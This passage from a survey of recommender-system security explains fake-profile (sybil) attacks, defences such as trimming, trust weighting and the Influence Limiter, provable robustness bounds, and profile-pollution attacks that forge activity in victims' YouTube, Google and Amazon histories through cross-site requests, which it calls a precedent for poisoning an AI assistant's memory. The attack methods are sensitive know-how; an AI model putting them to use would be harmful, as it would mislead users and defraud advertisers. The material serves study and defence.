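Dropping a fifth of the ratings reduced the effect of the largest attack by about a third and raised the average error by only 3%, but it did nothing against the smallest attack. Dropping half worked well against the smallest attack but barely at all against the largest, probably because there were enough fakes to look like the film's real audience. The average film in this data set has about 250 ratings, and a 10% attack adds 604. This doesn't explain why dropping a fifth worked best against the largest attack, and results from four films may not be typical.

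In the table, an attacker who knows that the site always drops a fifth of the ratings does best with a 2% attack, which moves predictions by 0.50. The 10% attack moves them less and needs 483 more accounts. In the worst case, trimming therefore reduces the shift from 0.61 to 0.50, not to 0.42.

The project treats this as a game in which the site chooses how much to trim and the attacker chooses how many fakes to add. A site that cares only about manipulation should switch at random between trimming a fifth and trimming half, so that the attacker can't tailor the number of fakes to the defence. By the figures above, using the lighter trim about 70% of the time would lower the worst average shift to about 0.47 but raise the average error to about 0.71. A site that cares mostly about accuracy would do better alternating between light trimming and none.

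### Using suspicion without deleting anyone

A loss function considers only how badly a rating fits. A detector can use other evidence, such as how closely an account's ratings match those of other suspects, and the recommender can use the detector's score as a weight:

$$\sum_{u,i} w_u\,(r_{u,i}-p_{u,i})^2$$

Here $w_u$ is close to 1 for an account that looks honest and close to 0 for one that looks fake. In the 25-fake example, a weight of 0.1 on every fake lowers the prediction from 4.3 to 3.0. If the detector misses five of the fakes and gives them full weight, the prediction is 3.5. So a detector can help even when fakes outnumber honest raters, as long as it gets most of them right.

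Mehta and Nejdl, whose detector looks for the users who explain least, used an all-or-nothing version. The model doesn't use suspects' ratings to learn about items, but it can still use them to learn the suspects' own tastes, so an honest person under suspicion can still get recommendations. However, the operator has to set the number of suspects in advance. One test fixed it at 7% of users, which on a site with 10,000 users and no fakes would exclude 700 honest people's ratings from what the model learns about items. Wang and colleagues' survey of poisoning attacks describes newer methods that learn a confidence level for each record during training.

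### How fakes can vouch for each other

A recommender can also weight users by how well their past ratings predicted other people's. *Is Trust Robust?* (O'Donovan and Smyth, 2006) found that fake accounts could gain influence under this method by predicting each other's ratings. Requiring accounts to build a record of accurate predictions may therefore be less of an improvement on weighting by similarity than it seems.

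Their system lets each account in turn act as the only neighbour for every other account. It counts a prediction as correct if it falls within 1.8 points of the rating the other person actually gave. An account's trust for a film is the share of its predictions for that film that were correct. The system ignores accounts with low trust and weights the rest by combining trust $t$ with similarity $s$:

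$$w=\frac{2st}{s+t}$$

Suppose seven honest people rated a film 3 or less and three rated it 4 or 5. For simplicity, assume each account's prediction is its own rating. A fake that gives the film a 5 is right about three of the ten people, so its trust is 30%. An honest user who gave it a 2 is right about six of the other nine, or 67%.

With 25 fakes, each is right about the other 24 and the three honest fans, so its trust rises to 27 out of 34, or 79%. The honest user is still right about six people, but their trust is now six out of 34, or 18%. If both have a similarity of 0.5 to the person receiving the recommendation, the fake counts for more than twice as much as the honest user.

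O'Donovan and Smyth tested this on 943 MovieLens users by pushing *Toy Story* with an average attack. They also tried letting only 100 accounts judge the others, choosing them in different ways. These are the approximate prediction shifts when the attack size was 15%:

| Method | Prediction shift |
|---|---|
| Ordinary user-user filtering | 0.8 |
| Trust, with every account as a judge | 1.6 |
| Trust, with 100 random or deliberately varied judges | 0.6 |
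| Trust, with 100 judges known to be genuine | 0.2 |

The version that doubled the attack's effect also made predictions 22% more accurate than ordinary filtering when there was no attack, so an operator who tested only for accuracy would have chosen it.

The 75% reduction in the last row depends on already knowing which accounts are genuine, so O'Donovan and Smyth treat it as an ideal. Why random judges helped is less clear, because a random sample should contain about the same share of fakes as the whole site. Choosing the oldest accounts as judges would stop an attacker who had just registered, but not one who had opened accounts early and waited.

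*Dependable Filtering* relies on trust links that users create themselves. Even if an attacker can open unlimited accounts and see everyone's ratings, the attack can spread only through honest users who have chosen to trust a fake account. Popular reviewers who secretly take payment could still do damage, since many people may already trust them.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Early tests suggested that factorization and related methods might already be robust enough. In 2006, Mobasher and colleagues grouped users with similar tastes and predicted from each group's average ratings, which dilutes the effect of any single fake profile. This made average attacks much less effective, while the mean prediction error rose only from 0.74 to 0.75 or 0.76. Cheng and Hurley objected that the standard attacks were designed for nearest-neighbour systems and didn't exploit the weaknesses of these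 models.

Later results supported the objection. One attack varied its fakes so that they would not all fall into the same group. With fakes equal to 5% of users, it raised the number of predicted ratings of 4 or more by 40%, compared with about 10% for an ordinary average attack. *Stability of matrix factorization for collaborative filtering* (2012) also concluded from theory that factorization resists a class of common attacks, but not attacks in general.

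Adversarial training tries to prepare a recommender for attacks that exploit it. In one form, the operator simulates an attacker during training:

1. Train the recommender on the real data.
2. Search for fake profiles that would do it the most damage.
3. Retrain with those profiles included, adjusting the model so that they change real users' predictions as little as possible.
4. Search for new fakes that work against the adjusted model, and repeat.

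A version of this training that needs less computation replaces the fake profiles with small changes to the numbers the model has learned, and trains the model to give good recommendations despite those changes. This is less realistic, because a real attack can greatly change the numbers for a few items and leave the rest unchanged.

The protection depends on the quality of the simulated attacker. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of attacks, *RecAD*, an "average attack" meant to promote films on MovieLens instead cut how often they appeared in users' top tens from 0.50% to 0.16%. Tang and colleagues' optimized attack raised it to 0.78%. A recommender trained only against the average attack would have been trained on fakes that didn't work. Even one trained against the optimized attack might fail against fakes built for a different goal, such as reaching only horror fans.

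*RecAD* mentions adversarial training but compares only detectors. Wang and colleagues also warn that researchers prepare data and set up attacks differently, so the gains reported in separate papers are hard to compare. A fair test would let the attacker design new fakes after the operator has finished training. A test that uses fakes designed for the undefended model shows only whether the defence stops an attack that wasn't adapted to it.

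### When the outlier is a real person

Like detectors, robust methods can treat an honest but unusual opinion like a fake one. Suppose seven people give an obscure film a 2 and three honest enthusiasts give it a 5. The average is 2.9, but using the Huber loss or removing the worst-fitting fifth of the ratings lowers the prediction to 2.4. A full factorization can do better by learning a separate number for the enthusiasts' taste, but it has little data to learn from unless many people share that taste.

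Trimming each user's ratings can also discard informative ones. If someone who mostly watches musicals loves one horror film, that rating may be among the first removed, although it is the best evidence that they would enjoy another horror film. The method drops a fixed share of ratings even when nobody is attacking the site.

*Recommending under Threat of Manipulation*, like Archimbaud and colleagues, reports accuracy across all users' ratings combined, which can hide this harm. In the trimming experiment, dropping a fifth of the ratings raised the average error by 0.02 stars. If the whole increase fell on a tenth of the ratings, the average error for those would rise by 0.2 stars. With the heavier trim, it would rise by 0.8 stars.

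Trust scores like O'Donovan and Smyth's can also leave a minority with little influence, because they measure how well each account predicts the ratings of everyone who rated the film. The three enthusiasts would predict each other's ratings well but not those of the other seven, so the system would give them little weight even when recommending the film to someone who shares their taste.

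## What limits on an attacker can be proved?

In O'Donovan and Smyth's system, fake accounts gained trust by predicting each other's ratings. A recommender can prevent this by letting only the user who will receive the recommendation judge an account. Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami built a defence on this idea and proved a limit on the harm an attacker can do. Unlike a test, a proof covers every way of writing fake ratings, including ways nobody has tried. But it holds only under its assumptions, and some of the limits below allow more harm than they first seem to.

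### Influence that an account has to earn

Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, described an algorithm that runs on top of an ordinary recommender. Their short letter, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, relates it to the older ideas of prediction markets, which reward people for improving a shared forecast, and online learning algorithms, which limit each participant's influence and adjust the limits over time.

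The algorithm keeps a separate set of *influence limits* for each user. For Ana, it works like this:

1. Give every other account the same tiny amount of influence over Ana's predictions.
2. When Ana needs a prediction for a film, go through the accounts that have rated it in order. For each one, ask the ordinary recommender what it would predict with that account's rating included.
3. Move the current prediction only part of the way to that figure. The account's influence sets the fraction, up to a maximum of 1.
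4. Once Ana has rated the film, check whether the account's rating would have made the prediction better or worse, and raise or lower its influence to match.

In symbols, let $q_j$ be the ordinary recommender's prediction with account $j$ included, $\tilde q_j$ the limited prediction after account $j$, $R_j$ the account's influence and $y$ Ana's eventual rating, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

$$\tilde q_j=(1-\beta_j)\,\tilde q_{j-1}+\beta_j\,q_j,\qquad \beta_j=\min(1,R_j)$$

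and, if the system measures error by its square, the account's influence changes by

$$\beta_j\left[(y-\tilde q_{j-1})^2-(y-q_j)^2\right]$$

Suppose the prediction is 0.5 when the algorithm reaches an account with an influence of 0.1. With this account's rating, the ordinary recommender would predict 0.9. The limited prediction moves a tenth of the way, to 0.54.

| | Ana likes the film (1) | Ana dislikes it (0) |
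|---|---|---|
| Squared error at 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Squared error at 0.54 | 0.212 | 0.292 |
| Squared error at 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.810 |
| Effect on Ana's prediction | 0.038 better | 0.042 worse |
| Change in the account's influence | +0.024 | −0.056 |

An account gains less influence than the improvement it brings when it helps, and loses more influence than the damage it does when it misleads. This is always true for squared error, because the penalty grows faster as a prediction gets further from the truth. Because an account's influence also can't fall below zero, the net damage it does over its whole life can't exceed the influence it started with.

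*The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) defines a recommender as *(n, c)-robust* if an attacker with $n$ sybils can't cause more than $c$ units of damage to its predictions. With squared error, one unit is the difference between a perfect prediction and a completely wrong one. To reach this standard, the Influence Limiter gives each account a starting influence of $c/n$. To limit 1,000 sybils to one unit of damage per user, a site would start each account at 0.001. Together, the sybils could then do no more net harm to Ana's predictions than one completely wrong prediction, however many films they rate.

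Because the limit is a net one, an attacker can build up influence by being helpful and use it later to do harm. Resnick and Sami weight every film equally, so a seller could improve Ana's predictions for twenty old films and then mislead her about the one new film that earns money. Ana would be no worse off by the algorithm's measure, but the seller would have got what they wanted. The sybils also have to rate early to get credit. An account that copies an honest rating after the algorithm has already used the original barely changes the prediction, so it gets little credit.

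### What honest raters lose

Genuine newcomers start at 0.001 too, because the algorithm can't distinguish them from sybils. Suppose a new account's ratings are good enough to cut the squared error by 0.1 each time. Its influence then grows by 10% per film, and it must rate 73 films that Ana also rates to reach full influence. For the first 49 of those films, it moves predictions less than a tenth of the way. In the small MovieLens data set, the average user has rated only 106 films, so few pairs of people are likely to have 73 in common.

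To withstand a million sybils instead of a thousand, the site has to start each account with an influence of 0.000001. The same honest newcomer then has to rate 145 films. This wait is only twice as long, for an attack a thousand times larger, because influence grows by multiplication. In general, the Influence Limiter discards information on the order of $\log(n/c)$ from each honest rater.

In 2008, Resnick and Sami proved that any (n, c)-robust recommender must discard at least this order of useful information from each genuine rater. IGERT's *Game theory to analyze online recommender systems*, a summary from a graduate research programme at the University of Michigan, notes that this is the worst case, so a recommender may do better when genuine ratings follow a helpful pattern.

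A simple attack shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose an attacker opens 1,024 accounts and has each one say "like" or "dislike" at random. After ten films, about one account will have matched Ana's opinion every time by luck. A system that trusts anyone with ten correct answers would trust that account. To avoid that, it has to ignore everyone's first ten ratings, including those from honest people. Each time the attacker doubles the number of accounts, one more rating becomes worthless as evidence.

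If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, no record is long enough to limit the damage. A recommender that limited the damage from any number of fake accounts (sybils) would have to discard all information from honest raters, making it useless as a collaborative filter. The guarantee therefore requires a limit on the number of accounts.

### Learning which data to believe

Van Roy and Yan proved a limit that depends on the share of fake profiles instead of their number. It covers recommenders that they call *linear*. Such a recommender learns how probable every possible combination of ratings is. If a share $r$ of the profiles is fake, then what it learns from all of them is a weighted average of what it would have learned from the honest profiles $Y$ and the fakes $Z$ separately:

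$$P(x\mid Y,Z)=(1-r)\,P(x\mid Y)+r\,P(x\mid Z)$$

The recommender in effect weighs two models of each new user, one based on honest profiles and one on fake profiles, by how well each fits the user's own ratings. If half the profiles are fake, the two models start with equal weight. After five ratings that are each twice as likely under the honest model, the odds in its favour rise to 32 to 1. The recommender does this without knowing which profiles are fake.

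The proof is short. Whatever the fakes contain, the mixture gives every combination of ratings at least $1-r$ times the probability that the honest profiles alone would give it. Van Roy and Yan measure distortion by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. That ratio is never more than $1/(1-r)$, so the total distortion across all of a user's ratings is at most $\ln(1/(1-r))$. Averaged over a user's first $n$ ratings, this gives

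$$\text{distortion}\le\frac1n\ln\frac1{1-r}$$

Divergence is hard to interpret, so Van Roy and Yan convert it into an error on a scale from 0 to 1. The root-mean-square change in the predictions is at most the square root of half the divergence:

$$\text{change in predictions}\le\sqrt{\frac1{2n}\ln\frac1{1-r}}$$

When ratings are simply "like" or "dislike", this is also a limit on how much the share of correct predictions can fall. To keep the fall to 0.05, or five percentage points, the site needs

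$$n\ge\frac{1}{2\times0.05^2}\ln\frac1{1-r}=200\ln\frac1{1-r}$$

With 10% fake profiles, the logarithm is 0.105 and $n$ is about 21. A recommender that is right 80% of the time without an attack would still be right at least 75% of the time on average. The table gives the approximate number of ratings for other cases.

| Share of profiles that are fake | Ratings for a fall of at most 5 points | Ratings for a fall of at most 1 point |
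|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 50 |
| 10% | 21 | 527 |
| 30% | 71 | 1,783 |
| 50% | 139 | 3,466 |

This limit holds even when half the profiles are fake and the attackers coordinate and know all the honest ratings. But the guarantee tightens only with the square root of the number of ratings, so making it five times as tight takes 25 times as many. That would require people to rate 3,466 films, which few will do.

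Van Roy and Yan suggest that a site could ask new users for 21 ratings before recommending anything. The formula doesn't quite support this, because it limits only the average distortion over the first 21 predictions, and the 22nd could be worse.

### Why nearest neighbours get no such protection

The bound doesn't apply to nearest-neighbour methods, and Van Roy and Yan constructed an example in which more ratings don't help at all. All honest users like the odd-numbered films and dislike the even-numbered ones, but they leave different pairs of films unrated. The attacker copies each honest profile once and fills in the missing pairs with the opposite opinions, so half of all profiles are fake.

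A new honest user rates the films in order. Each time the system predicts an odd-numbered film, the user's nearest neighbours fall into three equal groups: honest users who like the film, fakes copied from those users, and fakes that have agreed with the new user so far but dislike this film. The prediction is therefore 2/3 when it should be 1. The fakes that disliked the film then drop out of the neighbourhood, but so do the honest users who left that pair blank. At the next pair, a new set of misleading fakes again makes up a third of the neighbours.

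The root-mean-square error over the odd and even films together stays at about 0.24, no matter how many films the user rates. For a linear recommender with the same share of fakes, the guaranteed limit on error drops below that after seven ratings and keeps falling.

In their test on Netflix ratings, Van Roy and Yan used 4,000 honest profiles and added enough fake ones to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total. The fakes promoted half of the 500 films. A linear method called kernel density estimation stayed below the theoretical limit, as did naive Bayes, which behaves like a linear method when it has enough data of the right kind. The nearest-neighbour method went far above the limit. Naive Bayes also made the most accurate predictions for users with long histories, so for those users it was both more robust and more accurate than nearest neighbours. But Van Roy and Yan acknowledge that none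 of their methods was competitive with the best recommenders of the time.

Kernel density estimation did especially well for users with few ratings because it counts blanks. Suppose half of the honest users like a film and the rest haven't rated it. A nearest-neighbour average predicts 1, while kernel density estimation treats the blanks as uncertainty and predicts about 0.75. If an attacker then doubles the number of profiles by adding equal numbers of dislikes and blanks, both predictions fall to 0.5. The kernel density prediction moves half as far, but it was also less helpful before the attack.

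### An average limit can hide one promoted film

Suppose half the profiles are fake, and each copies an honest user's ratings of every film except the one it promotes. Honest users like that film 20% of the time, and all the fakes like it. Ana's ratings of other films can't show whether the honest or the fake profiles better predict her tastes, because both predict the same ratings for those films. A linear recommender therefore raises its estimate that Ana will like the promoted film from 20% to 60%, and the estimate won't fall however many other films she rates.

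The bound still holds. If Ana rates 139 films and only one prediction is wrong, by 0.4, the root-mean-square change is 0.4/√139, or about 0.03, which is below the guaranteed limit of 0.05. With 10% fakes, the same attack would raise the estimate only to 28%, so linear methods do restrain smaller attacks.

Van Roy and Yan acknowledge that their results guarantee nothing about individual products. They argue that a limit on the worst case may be impossible, and that a system could still count as reasonably robust if attackers tried to distort many products and succeeded with only one. That is a fair standard for the operator of a large catalogue, but it is less reassuring to a competitor of the one product that attackers did distort.

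### Certifying part of a list

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) guarantees part of each user's recommendation list against attack. The method trains many small recommenders, each on a random sample of users, and recommends the items that most of them recommend. When fake users are rare, many samples contain none, so the attack doesn't change the output of the recommenders trained on those samples.

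Suppose a site has 943 real users and 10 fakes, and each recommender learns from a sample of 20 accounts. About four in five samples contain no fakes. Suppose also that, of the recommenders trained on clean samples that include Ana, 70% recommend one film to her and 20% recommend a rival. Then, whatever the fakes contain, the first film gets at least 56% of the votes from all the recommenders whose samples include her, and the rival gets at most 36%, even if every recommender trained on a contaminated sample votes for the rival.

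Jia and colleagues call a recommender *(e, r)-provably robust* for a user if at least $r$ of the user's top $N$ items stay on the list whenever there are at most $e$ fake users. The guarantee holds even if each fake user rates any number of items and the attacker can see all the data and the algorithm. The method works with any underlying recommender. It isn't practical to train a recommender on every possible sample, so the method trains on a manageable number of samples and uses the results to estimate limits on the votes. In tests on MovieLens without an attack, it recommended about as well as a single recommender trained on all the data.

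However, the certificate protects the list as a whole. Jia and colleagues present it as a defence against attempts to damage recommendations generally. A push attack needs only one place, so if the certificate guarantees 8 of Ana's 10 films, an attacker may still be able to put a promoted film in one of the other two places. Smaller samples are more likely to be free of fakes, but they give each recommender less to learn from, which could matter most to people whose tastes few others share.

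### Ten billion fake voters

*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) reported a recommender that still worked with up to 10 billion sybils voting for each item. It suits sites such as Digg, where a news story is either worth reading or not. The algorithm runs separately for each user and starts with no trust in any other account.

If the accounts voting for a story have enough combined trust, the algorithm recommends it. If no story has enough, it picks one at random. When a random pick turns out to be good, the algorithm doubles the trust of its voters and splits a small fixed amount among those who had none. When any recommended story turns out to be bad, the algorithm halves the trust of its voters.

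An account gains no trust by voting for a good story that already has enough trusted votes. Without this rule, sybils could build a good record by voting for obvious hits, which helps no one, and later use it to promote bad stories. The rule also stops some honest voters from gaining trust, but Yu and colleagues proved that no other design could do better by more than a constant factor.

The guaranteed maximum number of bad stories Alice reads grows in proportion to $D\log M$. $M$ is the largest number of sybils voting on any one story, and $D$ is the smallest number of honest, like-minded users whose votes cover a large share of the good stories. $D$ is usually small because a few enthusiasts cast a large share of the votes. With 1,000 honest voters per story, increasing the number of sybils from 1,000 to 10 billion less than triples the maximum.

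Yu and colleagues ran a simulation based on a year of Digg data, with an average of 1,239 honest voters per story. Under the worst attack with 10 billion sybils, about 12% of recommendations were bad. This fell to 4% if the user had been on the system for a month before the attack started. They also count bribed and stolen accounts as sybils, so the guarantee covers paid reviewers too.

This doesn't contradict Resnick and Sami's lower bound, because although the attacker can create unlimited accounts over time, only $M$ of them can vote on the same story, and the damage still grows with the logarithm of $M$. A site can limit $M$ by making voters' computers solve a puzzle every week once a story has too many votes. The guarantee also holds only if Alice uses the site long enough to learn whom to trust, a reasonable share of the stories are good, and like-minded people vote. It doesn't cover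 star ratings, which is why Yu and colleagues exclude Netflix and Amazon.

### Protecting every honest group at once

Many detectors and robust methods work badly for people with unusual tastes. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) gives a guarantee that covers every honest group at once, so it protects both horror fans and lovers of musicals even though their ratings conflict. Nobody has to identify the groups beforehand.

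The protocol decides whether a proposed interaction should go ahead, such as a user watching a film. It keeps a probability for every possible pair, starts them all at 1, and adjusts them slowly as it learns how interactions turned out. Christiano compares each group's total benefit with what it would have gained if its members had known from the start which people and items to deal with. If there are $N$ participants, counting both users and items, and an average of $k$ proposals per participant, the shortfall is at most of the order of

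$$\rho\,N\,k^{2/3}$$

where $\rho$ is the largest possible gain or loss from one interaction. Each additional sybil therefore adds a cost of the order of $\rho k^{2/3}$, and Christiano also proves that no protocol can get this below the order of $\rho k^{1/2}$.

Small groups have to wait a long time for useful protection. For a group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of all participants, the possible shortfall per member per proposal is on the order of $\rho/(\alpha k^{1/3})$ after $k$ proposals each. If the group's share is a tenth and the unknown constant is 1, then after 1,000 proposals each the guarantee still allows a shortfall as large as the biggest possible gain. Reducing that to a tenth takes a million proposals each.

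Christiano notes that the Influence Limiter and DSybil put tighter limits than his protocol on the damage each sybil can do, but they need the same source to advise a user many times. His protocol also works when two people rarely meet again and know each other only through a long chain of others. But it only accepts or rejects proposals. It can't rank hundreds of good films, and that kind of ranking is most of what a recommender does.

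### When attackers use the guarantee

A proof about one kind of harm can give attackers a way to cause another. Some recent recommenders use a statistical method called conformal risk control to guarantee that the average rate of unwanted items stays below a chosen limit. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) applies this method, using clicks on "Not Interested" to set the system's filter.

Suppose the limit on the average rejection rate is 5% and honest users reject 4.5% of what they see. If 1% of users start rejecting everything, the average rises to about 5.5%, and the system has to filter more strictly. If it uses one filter for everyone, honest users lose items they would have liked, even though the guarantee about unwanted content still holds.

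*With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks on data from a large video-sharing platform. A coordinated 1% of users lowered a standard ranking score for everyone else by up to 20%, and they needed little or no knowledge of the algorithm. They could not hide content from a chosen group of people using reports alone, so the attack could cause general damage but would be of limited use to a seller. De Toni and colleagues reduced the harm by giving each user a separate guarantee instead of one for the whole population.

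### The user's own ratings have to be honest

That remedy gives more weight to what each user tells the system, which the Influence Limiter and Van Roy and Yan's bound also depend on. The Influence Limiter scores every account by whether it predicted the target user's ratings. Van Roy and Yan assume the target user's ratings follow the pattern of the honest data, which is why a longer history helps the recommender discount the fakes. Both proofs assume the attacker can write anything in other profiles but can't alter the target user's profile.

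If an attacker can write in Ana's history, the Influence Limiter will give influence to the wrong accounts. Suppose a sybil starts with an influence of 0.001, and the attacker forges ratings in Ana's name that agree with it. If each forged rating makes the sybil appear to cut the squared error by 0.24, as in one of the cases above, the sybil reaches full influence after 33 forged ratings. By the algorithm's measure, the sybil has done no damage, because the algorithm compares predictions with the forged ratings and not with what Ana likes.

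A linear recommender fails in a similar way. Starting from even odds, five honest ratings, each twice as likely under the honest theory as under the fake one, moved the odds to 32 to 1 against the fakes. If the five ratings were instead forged, and each was twice as likely under the fake theory, the odds would move to 32 to 1 in the fakes' favour, and each further forgery of this kind would double those odds.

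## What if the attacker writes into the victim's own history?

An attacker could add false activity to Ana's history without her password if she opened the attacker's web page. *Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013) demonstrated this with pages that added false activity to a visitor's YouTube, Google or Amazon history, which changed what those sites showed that person. This kind of profile pollution is the closest precedent for attacks on an AI assistant's memory.

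### How a web page can act for its visitor

When someone is logged in to a site, their browser attaches proof of the login to requests it sends there, even when another site's page triggers them. An attacker can exploit this with a page containing an invisible element whose address is a Google search for some product. When a user who is logged in to Google visits the page, their browser fetches that address and Google records the search as theirs. This attack, called cross-site request forgery, requires neither the user's password nor a flaw in the browser.

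On YouTube, the attack took two forged requests per video. One made it look as if the user had started the video, and the other as if they had watched it for a long time. To promote a video, Xing and colleagues forged viewings of "seed" videos, which YouTube linked to the target because the same people tended to watch both. They didn't forge viewings of the target itself because YouTube didn't recommend videos that a user had already seen. If a seed also brought up unwanted videos, they sent only the first request for the unwanted ones, so YouTube treated those as watched but not enjoyed and stopped recommending them.

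### From new accounts to real ones

Xing and colleagues picked 100 channels at random from YouTube's 2,000 most-subscribed, chose 25 target videos from each, and polluted the viewing histories of new accounts to promote them. When they then opened 114 test videos, target videos appeared beside all of them, for every channel, and filled both places YouTube reserved for personalized suggestions. The attack also promoted a new channel with only two videos. About 65 viewings by volunteers, who watched one and then the other, had been enough to link the two videos.

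A fresh account has no viewing history except what the attacker adds. In a harder test, 22 volunteers with long viewing histories let the researchers pollute their accounts to promote 15 videos from a moderately popular channel. Each volunteer then watched three videos of their own choice. For 14 of the 22 (64%), at least one promoted video appeared beside all three.

Xing and colleagues attacked both of the ways Google personalized search results. Google used a person's last few searches to interpret the next one, so someone who had just looked for "inexpensive furniture" would see cheaper results for "maternity clothes". It also used the person's whole search history to learn their lasting interests.

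| | Recent searches | Whole search history |
|---|---|---|
| Forged searches | 1–3 keywords specific to the target page | 25 related keywords |
| Success in moving up a page already in the top ten | 44% of 846 | 17% of 4,959 |
| Success in moving a page from the second or third screen of results to the first | 28% of 1,290 | Under 1% of 11,020 |
| Share of successful attacks that also worked on ten volunteers' accounts | 97% | 78% |
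| Duration | Ten minutes or four searches, whichever came first | 72 of 100 promotions survived 60 more searches |

The figures for the whole history are somewhat generous to the attacker. Each page got 25 attempts with different keywords, and the page counted as a success if any attempt raised its rank and kept it raised through 20 unrelated searches. But a real attacker could test keywords on a spare account first.

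Amazon based these recommendations on the products a visitor had just viewed and on their latest search. It stored both in the browser, so the attack worked even on people who weren't logged in. Xing and colleagues tried to promote the 100 best-sellers in each of 32 categories and got about 78% of them onto the visitor's home page. Gift cards had the lowest success rate, at 5%, because Amazon kept recommending its own.

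Obscure products were harder to promote through pollution, although they were the easiest to promote in Lam and Riedl's shilling attacks on user-user filtering. Pollution usually relies on links that real customers have already created between products, and a product that hardly anyone buys has few such links.

A site could defend itself by accepting only requests that carry a secret token from its own pages. Xing and colleagues point out that this would also stop the site from using what its users do elsewhere on the web for personalization. YouTube could instead have checked whether the time between the two requests matched the length of the video. An attacker could get around that by waiting between requests or by using a very short seed video. A two-second video led YouTube to recommend several long ones.

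### Polluting visitors for profit

*Your Online Interests* (Meng, Xing and colleagues, 2014) describes how the owner of a website that carries advertising could make money from pollution. Advertisers pay more to reach people with certain interests, so the owner invisibly loads health or business pages in each visitor's browser. The ad exchange, which auctions the advertising space, records those topics as the visitor's interests, and the site earns more from the ads it shows next. The main victims are the advertisers, who pay extra to reach people who don't want their products.

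Meng and colleagues tested this on DoubleClick, Google's ad exchange, by replaying a week of browsing by 619 real people. They polluted each simulated profile once and then loaded a test page every hour for 50 hours. The result depended on the kind of targeting:

- *Re-marketing* shows a company's ads to people who have visited its site. After a forged visit to one such company, its ads took up 56% of the space on average and 74% at most, compared with about 2% without pollution. With five companies, the average rose to 88%.
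- *Behavioural targeting* infers broader interests from many pages. Forged visits to up to three sites raised the chosen category's share of ads by at most 12 percentage points, though the effect lasted the full 50 hours.

On 19 popular websites, the estimated gain in advertising revenue averaged 2% from behavioural pollution, 30% from re-marketing and just under 34% from both together. Results for individual sites ranged from a slight loss to more than double the revenue. Meng and colleagues calculated these figures from a published index of ad prices, not from actual earnings.

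One proposed defense is for an ad exchange to wait before letting a page visit affect a user's profile, which would deny the attacker an immediate reward. But advertisers use re-marketing to reach shoppers soon after a visit, so a delay would make re-marketing less useful to them.

### One or two changes in a sequence

Many newer recommenders are *sequential*: they read a user's latest actions in order and predict the next one. An attacker can add entries to such a history, repeat the target item in it, or replace some of what is there. Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders*, tested replacement, with an attacker who knows the model completely:

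1. Calculate how strongly the prediction depends on each entry in the history.
2. Choose the one or two entries that matter most.
3. Replace each with a fairly similar item that moves the prediction towards the target.

In a MovieLens data set where the average user had rated 165 films, changing two entries in a user's history raised the target film's chance of reaching the top ten from 15% to 44% for one recommender. Two changes meant to spoil the recommendations reduced how often the film the person really chose next appeared in the top ten, from 82% to 33%. Such high starting rates suggest that the test ranked each film against a small sample rather than the whole catalogue, so the differences between these percentages are more informative than the percentages themselves.

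Yue and colleagues also trained recommenders on deliberately altered histories. This reduced the damage from spoiling attacks by about a third on average, with little loss of accuracy.

*Potent but Stealthy* (Su, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that changes users' histories before the recommender learns from them. The attack program, CREAT, replaces a few entries in some real users' histories with the item the attacker wants to promote, and learns by trial and error which entries to replace. On Amazon beauty products, it got that item into the top ten for 26% of one recommender's users, up from zero before the attack. The best rival method reached 1%. Because the recommender trains on the altered histories, the attack can also reach people whose own histories are untouched. Su and colleagues conclude that no effective defence against such attacks exists yet.

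### Why defences against fake crowds miss it

In *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019) compared anonymous and logged-in attacks on live sites. They repeatedly visited pairs of items in succession so that the site would recommend one alongside the other. Anonymous visits could succeed only by changing what everyone saw, while visits from a logged-in account had to change only what that account saw.

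| Site | Pairs that changed for everyone | Pairs that changed for the logged-in account |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 7% | 68% |
| 360 App Market (Chinese app store) | 82% | 88% |
| Taobao (Chinese online shop) | 30% | 44% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0% | 4% |

The gap is widest on YouTube, perhaps because a few fake visits are a small share of all visits to the site but a much larger share of one person's history.

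Detectors built for shilling find little that looks suspicious in a polluted profile. The account and most of its history are real, and its owner would pass a human check or confirm a purchase. If an attacker forges a 5 for the little-known new film in the RDMA example, in the name of someone with 106 honest ratings, that person's score rises by only about 0.002. An ordinary honest user in the example already scored 0.016. In the YouTube attack, the target videos weren't in the polluted history.

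Group detectors work only when there is a group to find, so they can miss pollution that affects a single person. Robust loss functions limit how much an odd rating changes what the system learns about an item, but the system can still use that rating to learn about the user. The proofs for the Influence Limiter and those of Van Roy and Yan even assume that the target user's own ratings are true.

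Polluting many accounts does leave a pattern. Zhang and colleagues also polluted accounts through a router that added hidden scripts to unencrypted web pages. They suggest looking for many users at one internet address who do the same thing, such as watching the same video. That could expose a hacked router in a café, but not a web page whose visitors come from all over the world.

### Does a long honest history dilute the false entries?

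The effect depends on how much of the history the system uses. Suppose an attacker has just added 25 false entries. The table shows the share of false entries among those the system uses.

| What the system uses | After 100 honest entries | After 10,000 honest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry, equally | 20% | 0.25% |
| The last 50 entries | 50% | 50% |
| Only the latest entry | 100% | 100% |

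Real systems roughly match all three kinds. Amazon's search-based recommendations used only the latest search. Yue and colleagues' recommenders read the last 200 entries in the MovieLens set above and the last 50 in their other data sets. One of these came from the music service Last.fm, where the average listener had played 9,739 tracks, so the recommender ignored nearly all of them. Re-marketing has no dilution, because a single visit can trigger the ads whatever else the person has done.

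One advantage of a short memory is that false entries soon drop out of it. In the Google results, forged recent searches worked almost as well on volunteers' accounts as on new ones but wore off within minutes. Forged long-term interests failed more often on the volunteers' accounts but could last through dozens of later searches.

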